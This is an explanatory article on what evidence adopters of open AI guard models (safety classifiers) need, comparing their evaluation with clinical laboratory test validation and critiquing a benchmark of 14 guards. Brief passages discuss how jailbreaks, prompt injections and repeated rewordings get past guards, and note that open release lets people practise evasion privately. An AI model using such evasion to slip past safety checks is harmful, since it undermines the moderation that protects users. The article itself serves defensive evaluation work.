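# What evidence a third-party AI guard model should supply before adoption

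## Guard models and how laboratory tests are validated

A guard model is a classifier that decides whether a message to an AI system, or the system's reply, breaks a safety policy, which is a set of written rules on what counts as harmful content. It works alongside a main model, usually the large language model that writes the replies, and is generally far smaller and cheaper to run. *LPG* (2026), a paper on guards that reason over written policies, calls these lightweight classifiers the dominant defence for systems built on language models.

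Many developers release their guards openly, so an organisation (the adopter) can download one and use it in its own product. The adopter then depends on figures that the developer produced from data the developer chose, and sometimes it has no figures at all. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write that online platforms rely on a very small number of opaque classifiers to find new child abuse images. They treat OpenAI's decision in November 2026 to publish evaluation details for one such classifier as rare.

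Medical laboratories have long had a similar problem, because they buy tests from manufacturers but are responsible for the results. US federal rules list what a laboratory must show about a test before reporting any patient results. The list is a useful standard for guards, though it fits them imperfectly in several places. For example, the operator of a homework-help chatbot might find a guard online and want to know whether to trust it. The chatbot receives 100,000 messages a day, 1% of which break its policy.

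### What a guard receives and returns

Shieldstral, for example, is a guard model that the French company Mistral AI released in August 2026. According to its technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026), each input has three fields. The instruction sets the context and the strictness, the query contains one yes/no question, and the document holds the content to judge, which can be a user's prompt, a model's reply, both together, or an image. The homework service might describe itself in the instruction as a site for schoolchildren, use the query to ask whether the text gives directions for making a weapon, and paste a pupil's message into the document field.

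The model computes one number for the answer "yes" and another for "no". Call them z_yes and z_no. A standard formula turns the pair into a score between 0 and 1:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The guard flags the message if the score passes a threshold. Mistral's default is 0.5, so the guard flags a message whenever "yes" outscores "no". If "yes" leads by 1, the score is 0.73. An adopter that wants fewer flags can raise the threshold to 0.9, which requires "yes" to lead by about 2.2.

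Other guards return words, such as Qwen3Guard, which Qwen (2025) announced in September 2025. It rates content as safe, controversial or unsafe and gives a category of harm. The middle level, "controversial", is for content whose harmfulness depends on context. The adopter has to decide how to handle that content, which has much the same effect as moving a threshold.

A guard model can check prompts before they reach the main model, check the main model's replies, or do both. Checking prompts stops harmful requests before any answer exists, while checking replies catches harmful answers to prompts that looked innocent. Some guards can do either job. In the *Qwen3Guard* documentation that Mozilla.ai publishes, a prompt on its own triggers prompt moderation, and adding the assistant's reply switches the model to response moderation. These are separate tasks, so a good result on prompts is no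 evidence about replies. The *Qwen3Guard-Stream* page describes a variant that checks each token (a word or piece of a word) of the reply individually, so the adopter can cut off an answer halfway through.

Guard models can screen training data as well as live chat. In *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, Ponak reports that Mistral built Shieldstral for its own use, both to screen its fine-tuning data and to moderate the inputs and outputs of the language models in Vibe, its AI agent. ROOST is a nonprofit that supports open safety tools. Ponak says other likely users of such a small model are people who host their own chatbot, nonprofits that moderate a platform, and frontier laboratories with tens of millions of training samples to screen.

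### Fixed categories, supplied policies and decision models

The oldest kind of guard has its harm categories built in. *AdaGuard* (2026) traces this design from early systems such as the Perspective API and the OpenAI Moderation API, which score text against a fixed list of categories, to guards built from language models. Meta's Llama Guard pioneered the language-model approach. Meta fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 on a safety dataset with six categories and had it return a structured safe-or-unsafe verdict (*Opir*, 2026).

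The lists have grown since. *CourtGuard* (2026) reproduces the list for Llama Guard 4, which includes violent crime, child exploitation, hate, defamation, copyright, professional advice and false election information. A homework service has little need for some of these categories, and the list has no obvious category for a pupil who asks the chatbot to take a graded exam, which a school may care about more than copyright.

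A newer kind of guard takes the policy as part of its input. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* argues that no single set of categories is correct, because the same content can be fine in a tool for cybersecurity research and harmful on a mental-health platform. In Shieldstral, the policy is the question in the query field. *SingGuard* (June 2026) describes a default policy with 8 main dimensions, 27 secondary categories and more than 80 specific risks, which the adopter can narrow, widen or replace with its own rules. The games company Roblox made the same argument for adaptable categories in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025). According to Ponak, the vast majority of open safety models released in 2026 accept an adopter's policy.

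The two kinds overlap. Llama Guard also receives its categories as prompt text that an adopter can edit. But the model was trained on examples that fit the original list, and *Opir* notes that changing the categories requires either carefully rewording the prompt or training the model further. Even a guard trained to follow any policy may not follow a given one. Ponak calls this an open question for evaluation, and adds that in ROOST's own tests Shieldstral did better with detailed, explicit policies than with terse ones.

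"Decision models" are the newest type. TypeSafe AI started the trend on 14 September 2026 with a general-purpose model called Jev. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) describes Jev as returning typed answers with probabilities, instead of generating text, within 70 to 500 milliseconds. It lists guarding prompts and detecting jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) among Jev's uses. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) reports that Microsoft followed within a month with Microsoft-Decision-1.

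Safety versions came quickly. Musubi's PolicyLM-1.7B reads the adopter's policy and scores several categories from 0 to 1 in one pass. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) recommends it for live chat, game lobbies and direct messages, where a model that takes seconds to write out a verdict is too slow. Zentropi released the open model CoPE-B-S1 on 22 October 2026. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) says the CoPE family is used in production at some of the world's largest websites, but doesn't name them.

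Decision models give no reasons for their outputs, which affects the evidence an adopter needs. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, had Jev score every city in the San Francisco Bay Area on whether it was a "Good city?". Cupertino scored highest and East Palo Alto lowest, but the output doesn't explain why. Willison grants that an ordinary language model's explanation may be unreliable, but Jev gives none to examine, so structured testing is the only way to find out what drives the score.

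The other is asking many questions at once. Zentropi warns that when a conventional language model gets several policy questions in one prompt, its verdict on one affects its verdict on the next. Zentropi trained CoPE-B-S1 to keep the answers independent, yet still suggests rerunning low-confidence decisions individually before any sensitive action. An adopter that plans to ask ten questions per message therefore needs results measured that way, since results for one question at a time describe a different use.

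### Hits, misses and false alarms

To score a guard, a tester compares its verdicts with reference labels, the verdicts that the tester treats as correct. Every item then falls into one of four groups. A hit is a harmful item that the guard flags, and a miss is a harmful item that it lets through. A false alarm is a harmless item that it flags, and a correct pass is a harmless item that it lets through. Suppose the homework service's guard produces these counts in a day:

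| | Guard flags | Guard lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 hits | 100 misses | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,950 false alarms | 94,050 correct passes | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers often call "recall", is the share of harmful items that the guard flags. Here it flags 900 of 1,000, or 90%, so the miss rate is 10%. Specificity is the share of harmless items that the guard lets through. Here it lets through 94,050 of 99,000, or 95%, so the false-alarm rate is 5%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged items that are harmful, which here is 900 of 5,850, or about 15%.

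More than five in six of the guard's flags fall on pupils who did nothing wrong, even with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, because the prevalence (the share of all items that are harmful) is low. On a test set in which half the items are harmful, the same guard would have a positive predictive value of about 95%.

The number of false alarms also depends on where the guard model is placed. If the service checks both the prompt and the reply, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%, a harmless exchange has two chances to be flagged. If the errors were independent, the service would wrongly interrupt about 9,650 exchanges a day instead of 4,950. The true number is probably lower, because a prompt and its reply share a topic and the errors on them are likely to overlap. Measuring it requires testing both checks together.

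### How a laboratory validates a test

The American rules come from the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). Ehrmeyer's *The New Method Validation Regulations* recounts that the regulations of February 1992 let a site accept the manufacturer's figures without checking them itself if it ran an unmodified test of moderate complexity that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. The final rules of January 2003 extended the validation requirement to all tests except "waived" ones, a class of simple tests exempt from most of the requirements.

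*Analytic Systems*, in the Code of Federal Regulations (42 CFR 493.1253, text current on 14 August 2026), requires a laboratory to verify any unmodified, FDA-cleared or approved test it introduces. The laboratory must show that its own figures for accuracy, precision and reportable range are comparable to the manufacturer's. It must also check that the manufacturer's normal values are "appropriate for the laboratory's patient population".

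A laboratory has the heavier duty of establishing a test's performance if it modifies a cleared test, uses a test whose manufacturer provides no performance specifications, or "introduces a test system not subject to FDA clearance or approval", which includes tests it develops in-house. It must produce its own figures for the four characteristics above and, where applicable, for "analytical sensitivity", "analytical specificity to include interfering substances" and "any other performance characteristic required for test performance".

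Government inspectors use the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) *State Operations Manual Appendix C* (2025), which explains what each item involves. To verify accuracy, a laboratory can test reference materials, compare its results with those of a reference method, or split samples and run one half through a method already shown to be accurate. For some yes/no tests, a set of known positive and negative samples is enough. To verify precision, the laboratory repeats the test within a run, between runs and on different days, and with different operators unless the system is fully automatic. Repeatedly running samples with known high and low values verifies accuracy, precision and range together.

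The guidance requires a laboratory to show that verification results agree with its own in-house performance, even if the manufacturer's representative carried out the verification. CMS also defines modification broadly. It can include changing the cutoff between positive and negative, skipping a step, switching from plasma to urine, or using a screening test for diagnosis.

The regulation lists the characteristics a laboratory must examine, sets a deadline for examining them, and requires the laboratory to document the work. It sets no general pass mark; the laboratory director and a clinical consultant judge whether the figures are "adequate to meet the clients' needs".

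### The same list for a guard

Each item on the laboratory's list has a counterpart for guard models, some closer than others.

| Laboratory requirement | Who must show it | Meaning in the laboratory | Counterpart for a guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Every laboratory | The method gives correct results; a yes/no test detects presence or absence | Sensitivity and specificity against reference labels |
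| Precision | Every laboratory | Repeated tests of the same sample agree | Repeatability: the same verdict on the same input |
| Reportable range | Every laboratory | The upper and lower limits of the test system | The languages, input lengths, content types and harms for which results exist |
| Reference intervals (normal values) | Every laboratory | Results typical of the laboratory's own patients | Scores and false-alarm rate on the adopter's ordinary harmless traffic |
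| Analytical sensitivity | Laboratories that establish performance | The smallest amount that the method can tell from a blank | Detection limit: the faintest or most diluted harmful content that the guard still flags reliably |
| Analytical specificity | Laboratories that establish performance | How far the method measures the substance it reports | Whether the guard flags breaches of the stated policy and leaves neighbouring content alone |
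| Interfering substances | Laboratories that establish performance | Burst blood cells, fats or medicines that distort a result | Interference: features of the input that change the verdict without altering whether the content is harmful |
| Any other characteristic | Laboratories that establish performance | Whatever else the test needs in order to work | Resistance to deliberate evasion |

Some laboratory and machine-learning terms are easy to confuse. Analytical sensitivity is the smallest amount a test can detect, while sensitivity is the share of positive items it catches. A guard can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, it may catch 99% of blatant threats but miss a threat in the ninth paragraph of an essay. "Precision" means repeatability in a laboratory and positive predictive value in machine learning, so it is better to avoid the word.

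Normal values could be the most important parallel with laboratory tests for the homework service. Pupils ask about genocide for history and explosives for chemistry, so a false-alarm rate measured on general chat traffic may greatly understate how often the guard wrongly flags their questions. Similarly, a normal range measured in adults may mislead a children's hospital.

The distinction between verifying and establishing performance also applies to guards. Read literally, the rule would require every adopter to establish performance, because no guard has FDA clearance or an equivalent. Under a milder reading, the requirement depends on how far the adopter departs from what the developer tested. A service that runs a fixed-category guard at its default threshold, on messages like those in the developer's tests, resembles a laboratory using an unmodified product. If the service writes its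 own policy or moves the threshold, it resembles a laboratory that changed a cutoff or an intended use, and the developer's figures no longer describe the guard as the service runs it.

Policy-reading guards make that kind of change very easy. Ponak presents the ability to redefine a safety policy by editing a sentence, with no retraining, as a strength. In laboratory terms, every such edit is a modification. Nobody will run a full validation after each one, but computing costs are a poor excuse for running none. According to Willison, running hundreds or even thousands of trial prompts through Jev costs a few cents. The main expense is paying people to decide again, under the new wording, which test items are harmful.

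### Where the comparison fails

The glucose concentration in a blood sample exists independently of the laboratory that measures it, but a policy defines what counts as harm, and adopters' policies may differ. Laboratories do choose cutoffs, but a cutoff divides an existing quantity, whereas a new policy changes what the guard is supposed to detect. Accuracy figures can hide the failure this causes. As Ponak points out, a guard can score well on a benchmark because its built-in judgement happens to agree with the rules, and then go wrong when an adopter's rules depart from that judgement. The closest laboratory concept is analytical specificity, which is whether a method measures what it reports.

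Guards also lack certified reference material. A laboratory can often calibrate against a substance of known value, while someone testing a guard has labelled datasets that disagree with one another. *Shieldstral* reports that many public safety datasets contain wrong labels, and describes removing the items on which an open-source language model disagreed with the label. This may reduce noise, but it also makes the remaining labels depend on another model's classification of what is harmful.

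Guard models differ less from laboratory tests on this point than they may seem to. The Code of Federal Regulations requires traceable calibration material only "if possible". It also requires laboratories that look for parasites to keep a reference collection of slides or photographs, which is similar to a set of carefully labelled messages. For new diseases that have no control material yet, CMS encourages laboratories to use several substitutes at once, and most of these have equivalents for guard models. Where a laboratory would split a specimen with another laboratory, an adopter can send the same messages to a second guard or to human reviewers. Running specimens in duplicate corresponds to submitting each message twice, and serial dilution of a known positive corresponds to burying a harmful sentence in more and more harmless text. In place of extra supervisory review before a result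 goes out, a person can check the flag before the service acts on it.

A deeper difference is that some users will reword a request until it passes, whereas blood samples do not adapt to the test. Sensitivity describes a single attempt at an ordinary harmful message. If each rewording had the example guard's 10% chance of getting through, independently of the others, at least one of ten attempts would get through about 65% of the time. Evasion is easier when a guard is openly released, because anyone can download it and practice in private.

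No regulator clears guard models before release. A laboratory that only verifies a test can rely on the FDA having already cleared or approved it, but the adopter of a guard can rely only on the developer's claims. Developers have been slow to provide even those, and Rodriguez and colleagues describe makers of child-safety classifiers as reluctant to be the first to publish, despite public calls for evidence.

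The comparison with laboratory tests largely holds despite these differences, which are reasons to demand more evidence from guards than from blood tests. The laboratory rule works the same way. It requires more evidence when a test has no clearance, and CMS encourages several substitutes when control materials are missing. Even if what counts as harm depends on policy, a developer still needs to address repeatability, because a guard that gives different verdicts on the same message is unreliable under any policy.

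However, collecting more of the same evidence is often useless. Suppose the homework service's reviewers wrongly label 1% of harmless messages as harmful and make no other mistakes. A day's traffic would then contain 1,000 truly harmful messages and 990 mislabelled ones. A perfect guard would flag only 1,000 of these 1,990, so its measured sensitivity would be about 50%. Ten days of traffic would give the same result with a smaller margin of error. Correcting it would take a clearer policy and better reviewers. Similarly, a larger sample of ordinary messages reveals almost nothing about whether a determined user could evade the guard, so testers have to search for wording that gets past it.

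The harder objection is that a nonprofit with one engineer cannot establish eight characteristics for every guard it considers. If the requirement leads it to run no guard at all, 1,000 harmful messages a day get through in the homework example instead of 100. Even medical regulators adjust their requirements to the case, as the exemption for waived tests shows, and a mistaken refusal to help with chemistry homework is rarely as serious as a wrong diagnosis.

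The objection mainly concerns who should do the work. CLIA assigns it to the laboratory whenever the manufacturer hasn't done it. Under the same rule, hundreds of adopters of an openly released guard would each have to measure the same repeatability and detection limit, and probably none would. The developer can measure both once for everyone, at least under the policies and settings it recommends. But it can't measure accuracy under an adopter's own policy or false alarms on the adopter's own traffic, because it has neither the policy nor the traffic.

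## Stating the intended use and fixing the reference labels

Before measuring a guard's accuracy, a developer has to decide what the guard is for and which verdicts count as correct. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends evaluating a new medical test on its "intended use population", the people the test is meant for. It also recommends that manufacturers define the condition the test detects and the benchmark for comparison before they present any results.

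### Writing an intended-use statement

An intended-use statement for a guard covers whose messages it checks, whether these are prompts or replies, their languages and length, the policy, what happens to a flagged item, and which uses are ruled out. The homework service might write this one:

> The guard checks messages that pupils aged 11 to 16 type to a homework-help chatbot, before the chatbot answers. The messages are in English and are 1 to 1,500 words long, including pasted worksheets and draft essays. The guard applies version 3 of the service's pupil safety policy, which bans sexual content, instructions for making weapons or drugs, encouragement of self-harm, and bullying, but allows factual schoolwork on these subjects. When the guard flags a message, the chatbot withholds its answer, tells the pupil why, and offers a staff review. The service does not use the guard to check the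 chatbot's replies, catch cheating, punish pupils, or assess whether a pupil is at risk of suicide.

Each clause of the intended-use statement affects which test results are relevant. For example, the statement covers only prompts, and prompt labels are a poor guide to whether replies are harmful. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected 41,944 prompt-and-reply pairs from seven open language models for *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 8.5% drew a harmful reply from any of the seven models. The prompt and reply labels agreed on 50.46% of pairs, barely more than chance.

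Input length matters because a guard may not process all the text it receives. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective API, the toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored only the first 501 characters of each input, and that its published documentation didn't mention this. A pupil's pasted essay would probably exceed that limit in its first paragraph.

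The same review of 241 papers shows why a statement should rule uses out. Researchers applied Perspective's toxicity score to hate speech, political incivility and the safety of language models, often without noting that these are different things. On tweets from members of the US Congress, its best F1 against human labels for political incivility was 0.33. (F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, and equals 1 only if both are perfect.)

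The number of false alarms an adopter can tolerate depends on what happens to flagged items. If the homework service had staff read every flag, the 5,850 flags a day in the earlier example would take 195 hours of work a day at two minutes each. The test set also needs labels that match the actions the adopter plans to take. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), a study of guards for images and text, uses four labels: allow, warn, review and refuse. A test set that only separates harmful from harmless can't show whether a guard warns when it should refuse.

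The policy is the hardest part to write, but adopters can start from existing ones. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced six policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open guard model that applies whatever policy it receives. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. OpenAI describes them as a starting point and urges developers to adapt them. The homework service would need to add a policy on bullying and make sure that the graphic violence policy allows pupils to write about the Battle of the Somme.

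OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), prepared with ROOST, recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate it, and examples close to the boundary. The guide advises against words such as "generally" and "usually". A rule in this style might allow an explanation of why gunpowder burns but ban quantities and assembly steps for an explosive. Human labellers can apply the same policy, so that the guard and the reference labels share a definition of harm.

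### Scores under different policies

The labels used to score a guard model depend on someone's policy about what to flag. Suppose one pupil swears about an essay and another politely asks how to build a pipe bomb. A toxicity detector will probably flag the swearing and miss the bomb request, while a guard whose policy lists dangerous crimes will do the reverse. Both may be applying their categories correctly, but each would look useless on a test set made up of the messages the other is designed to flag.

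Labels can differ in meaning even within one dataset. In the collection that Mishra and colleagues assembled, "malicious" refers to harmful instructions in prompts from one source. In prompts from two other sources, it refers to prompt injections, which are text that tries to override a system's instructions. An injection can be about a harmless subject, so a guard designed to detect only harmful subjects would miss it and score lower, even though detecting injections was not its task.

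*AprielGuard* (2025), the report on another guard, states that existing datasets and guards often use incompatible categories. It therefore compares guards only on broad yes/no verdicts. This makes comparison possible but doesn't remove the mismatch, because any item that one policy includes and another leaves out still counts as an error for some guard.

Developers often avoid the mismatch by training and testing a guard under one policy, as Meta did with Llama Guard. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) tests image guards under five policies, including some absent from training. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses a stricter measure. It pairs each image with two policies that require opposite verdicts, and counts a guard as correct only if it gets both right. A guard that ignored the policy would give the same verdict both times, so it would get half the individual items right but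 none of the pairs.

The supplied rules must also resemble real ones. *SafePyramid* (2026) criticises an existing test for using rules such as "Never use emojis", because checking those is closer to following instructions than to applying a safety policy. Ponak and colleagues pose four questions for choosing a guard and put accuracy on the adopter's own policy ahead of cost, speed and ease of adjustment.

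### Who makes the labels

Good reference labels come from people who read each item independently and compare it with the written policy. The developer should publish that policy, the number and background of the labellers, how often they agreed before discussion, and how they settled disputes. Labellers should not see the guard's verdicts, which could influence their own.

Labellers usually need practice first. For *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), three people with at least two years' experience in AI safety separately labelled 50 sample items as harmful, potentially harmful or safe. They discussed their differences until they agreed on every ambiguous case. The homework service could do this with teachers, who know what an ordinary chemistry question looks like. Disagreement during practice often means the policy is unclear, and rewriting a rule takes much less work after 50 items than after 5,000.

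In *Guarding with Judgment*, two people labelled every item and agreed on 23,787 of 27,819 labels (85.5%). The other 4,032 went to adjudication, as did 932 on which the two people agreed but a separate model's assessment differed. Including those 932 was sensible because two people can make the same mistake. But the remaining 22,855 labels were not adjudicated, so corrections to agreed labels lean towards the model's view. The model used for this check should therefore not be the guard under test or a close relative of it.

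Labels on difficult items are much less certain. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used safety dataset. They chose prompts that a set of trained classifiers had rated about as likely to be harmful as harmless. The new labels matched the originals on only 72% of the prompts, and most disagreements were on adversarial prompts. If the new labels are right, a perfect guard scored against the original labels would appear to be wrong on 28% of these prompts. The label error rate across the whole dataset is probably lower, because these prompts were unusually hard, but hard prompts are where good guards differ most from mediocre ones.

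### Cohen's kappa

The share of items on which two labellers agree can be high for trivial reasons. If each marks a random 1% of messages as harmful, they will agree on 98%, nearly always by both choosing "harmless". Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Measuring agreement among several raters* gives the formula as:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* finds Pe by multiplying the two labellers' shares for each category and adding the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

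Mishra and colleagues had two people label the same 1,050 prompt-and-reply pairs. One marked 161 as harmful and the other 103, and they agreed on 92.57%. Those figures imply the following counts:

| | Second labeller: harmful | Second labeller: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labeller: harmful | 93 | 68 | 161 |
| First labeller: safe | 10 | 879 | 889 |
| Total | 103 | 947 | 1,050 |

Observed agreement is (93 + 879) / 1,050, or 0.926. Chance agreement is (161/1,050 × 103/1,050) + (889/1,050 × 947/1,050), or 0.779. Kappa is (0.926 − 0.779) / (1 − 0.779), or 0.664 when calculated from the unrounded values. At least one person marked 171 pairs as harmful, but both did so for only 93 of them, or 54%, which neither observed agreement nor kappa shows.

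By comparison, kappa was 0.55 among the people who relabelled the difficult prompts for Ferrao and colleagues. But values from different datasets aren't strictly comparable, because kappa also depends on how common harmful items are. The FDA warns of this, and also warns that raters can agree and still be wrong. If a developer publishes the full table of counts, readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

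### Labels made by another model

Many developers use a model to label their data because human labelling is slow and expensive and exposes people to disturbing material. Model labels can be no noisier than human ones. In the sample of 1,050 pairs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed with one person 95.4% of the time and with the other 92.6%, at least as often as the two people agreed with each other. Mishra and colleagues published that check and then used the model to label the whole collection.

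The greater danger is that a guard and the labelling model may share mistakes. If a developer trains a guard on one model's verdicts and then tests it on more of that model's verdicts, the guard scores well for copying the errors. Hartmann and colleagues describe this circularity with Perspective, which researchers used to label data, filter training text, and grade the resulting systems. Having several models vote may not solve the problem if they learned from similar data. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) relabelled 32,460 items from nine datasets under one list of 15 categories, adding human adjudication to the votes of several language models.

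A labelling model can also change without notice. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web sentences cut in two. The original scores dated from before September 2020. By February 2023, the number of prompts it labelled toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was the same. Scores for "threat" changed the most.

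Even a stable labelling model may follow a different policy from the published one. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity required a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people out of a discussion, but its labellers could mark a comment toxic for either reason alone, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Nobody will be able to recheck the scores after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* lists as the last day of its API.

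### Percent agreement with an imperfect reference

The FDA reserves "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing whether a condition is present. If a manufacturer compares its test with a weaker method, the FDA recommends calculating the same figures but calling them "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". These names show that the figures measure agreement with another fallible method.

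The difference can be large. Take a guard with a true sensitivity of 95% and a true specificity of 98%, and 10,000 items of which 10% are harmful. The labellers catch 90% of the harmful items and wrongly mark 5% of the harmless ones. If the guard's errors are independent of the labellers' errors, the counts are:

| | Labelled harmful | Of these, guard flags | Labelled harmless | Of these, guard flags |
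|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 truly harmful | 900 | 855 | 100 | 95 |
| 9,000 truly harmless | 450 | 9 | 8,550 | 171 |
| Total | 1,350 | 864 | 8,650 | 266 |

The guard flags 864 of the 1,350 items labelled harmful, so its apparent sensitivity is 64%. Most of the shortfall comes from the 450 harmless items mislabelled as harmful, nearly all of which the guard correctly lets through. Its apparent specificity is hardly affected, at 97%. At the homework service's prevalence of 1%, the same guard and labellers would produce an apparent sensitivity of only 16%.

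Suppose a second guard copies the labellers' verdicts exactly. It actually misses 10% of harmful items and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, so it is worse than the first guard in both respects, yet it scores 100% against their labels. Imperfect labels can therefore reverse a ranking as well as lower scores. They can also overstate a test's performance. In the FDA's example of 220 patients, a test had a positive percent agreement of 90.9% but a true sensitivity of 86.3%.

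The FDA advises against correcting labels by rechecking only the items on which the guard and the label disagree, a practice it calls "discrepant resolution." Rechecking these items can only turn disagreements into agreements, so the recalculated score can't fall. In the example above, deciding each disputed label by flipping a coin would raise the apparent sensitivity from 64% to about 80%.

A perfect arbiter would bring the estimate to 95.5%, very close to the truth, but only because the errors were independent. An arbiter who reviews only disagreements never sees the mistakes that a guard and its labels share. The tester therefore also has to recheck a random sample of the items on which they agree, and account for that sampling in the calculation.

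Guard developers can still report "sensitivity" if they measure it against a suitable reference standard. The FDA lets an expert panel construct a reference standard where none exists, provided that the manufacturer describes the standard clearly and the panel works independently of the new test's results. Labels from trained people applying an adopter's written policy come close to such a standard, but scores from a toxicity classifier do not.

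### A benchmark of 14 guards

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 open guards on 79,331 English items covering violence, hate speech, harassment, sexual content, self-harm, profanity, threats and health misinformation. The items came from four public datasets:

| Source | Items kept | Harmful | Harmless | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
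| RealToxicityPrompts | 67,521 | 31,583 | 35,938 | Perspective score above or below 0.5 |
| BeaverTails | 11,553 | 11,553 | 0 | Human labels |
| StrongREJECT | 154 | 154 | 0 | All count as harmful |
| HarmBench | 103 | 103 | 0 | All count as harmful |

The harmless items are all fragments of web text from RealToxicityPrompts, labeled harmless based on an automatic score. Because none are requests to a chatbot, the benchmark can't measure how often a guard wrongly flags innocent requests.

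The ranking below is by sensitivity, though under the FDA's rule, most values in that column should be called positive percent agreement. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published figures.

| Rank | Guard | Parameters | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen Guard | 4B | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% |
| 2 | Nemotron Safety | 8B | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31% |
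| 3 | WildGuard | 7B | 73.8% | 72.9% | 33% |
| 4 | MD-Judge | 7B | 70.9% | 73.2% | 31% |
| 5 | Granite Guardian | 8B | 68.8% | 76.8% | 25% |
| 6 | DynaGuard | 8B | 66.6% | 77.2% | 24% |
| 7 | DuoGuard | 0.5B | 63.6% | 76.1% | 24% |
| 8 | EthicalEye | 270M | 60.3% | 67.1% | 36% |
| 9 | PoliteGuard | 110M | 58.7% | 56.9% | 54% |
| 10 | GuardReasoner | 3B | 51.1% | 74.0% | 22% |
| 11 | ShieldGemma | 2B | 45.5% | 82.2% | 12% |
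| 12 | Llama Guard | 12B | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11% |
| 13 | gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7% |
| 14 | MetaHateBERT | 110M | 15.8% | 65.4% | 10% |

Harsh and colleagues rank guards by sensitivity because they consider missed harmful content a greater risk than false alarms. This ranking reflects a judgement about use and favours guards that flag freely. Qwen Guard comes first but flags 46% of the harmless items and would rank fifth by overall accuracy. A homework service that blocks every flagged message could reasonably prefer a guard much lower in the table.

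The paper also concludes that larger guards are not safer and describes the relationship between size and detection as inverse. But the correlation it reports is weakly positive (r = 0.21, p = 0.48). Its sample of 14 guards, built in different ways, is too small to settle the question.

Moving the cutoff for the toxicity labels changes the results dramatically, even though every verdict from the guard stays the same. Qwen Guard's figures are:

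| Label threshold | Share of items labelled harmful | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90.6% | 71.2% | 96.5% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 84.0% | 68.8% |
| 0.7 | 24.4% | 92.3% | 33.8% |

Harsh and colleagues report that the rankings are stable across thresholds. This is true of the top three guards, but PoliteGuard, a politeness classifier, falls from fourth at 0.3 to tenth at 0.7. They defend the choice of 0.5 by saying that F1 peaks there, but in their figures it peaks at 0.4 for each of the top five guards. In any case, the threshold should come from a policy, because choosing the one that gives guards the best scores makes the definition of harm depend partly on how the guards behave.

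How Qwen Guard's middle verdict, "controversial", is counted matters just as much. Counting it as unsafe gives a sensitivity of 83.97% and a positive predictive value of 68.79%. Counting it as safe lowers sensitivity to 46.75%, raises positive predictive value to 89.12%, and drops the guard from first place to tenth. The FDA suggests reporting both sets of figures when a test can return an unclear result. Harsh and colleagues do so, but their main ranking uses only the figures that count "controversial" as unsafe. An adopter should look at the set that matches how its product will handle "controversial" messages.

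Individual labels also have problems. Each toxicity label averages the scores of a sentence's opening and its continuation, although Harsh and colleagues say they evaluated only prompts. If the guards saw only the opening, an innocent start (0.2) with a vicious ending (0.9) would average 0.55, and a guard that let the start through would be counted as missing a toxic prompt. Threats were the hardest category, with an average sensitivity of 43%. That may partly reflect old labels, since Perspective's threat scores changed most when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the dataset.

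Results by category show the effect of different policies. EthicalEye caught 92.3% of profanity but 18.6% of violence, while Llama Guard caught 12.1% of profanity and 80.7% of violence. Llama Guard may have missed most profanity because its list of harms has no category for it. Harsh and colleagues suggest instead that Llama Guard relies on matching keywords, but swearing is the easiest kind of content to catch that way.

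### The policy given to gpt-oss-safeguard

The low score for gpt-oss-safeguard should be interpreted with particular care because this guard applies a policy that its user supplies. Harsh and colleagues say they gave it "NIST category-specific policy prompts" but do not print the text. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a risk framework with safety as one broad heading, which the researchers themselves divided into the eight categories. Readers therefore can't tell whether the prompts defined ordinary swearing as a violation, or whether the guard received one category at a time or all eight together. OpenAI's guide warns that adding policies to a prompt causes a small but meaningful loss of accuracy.

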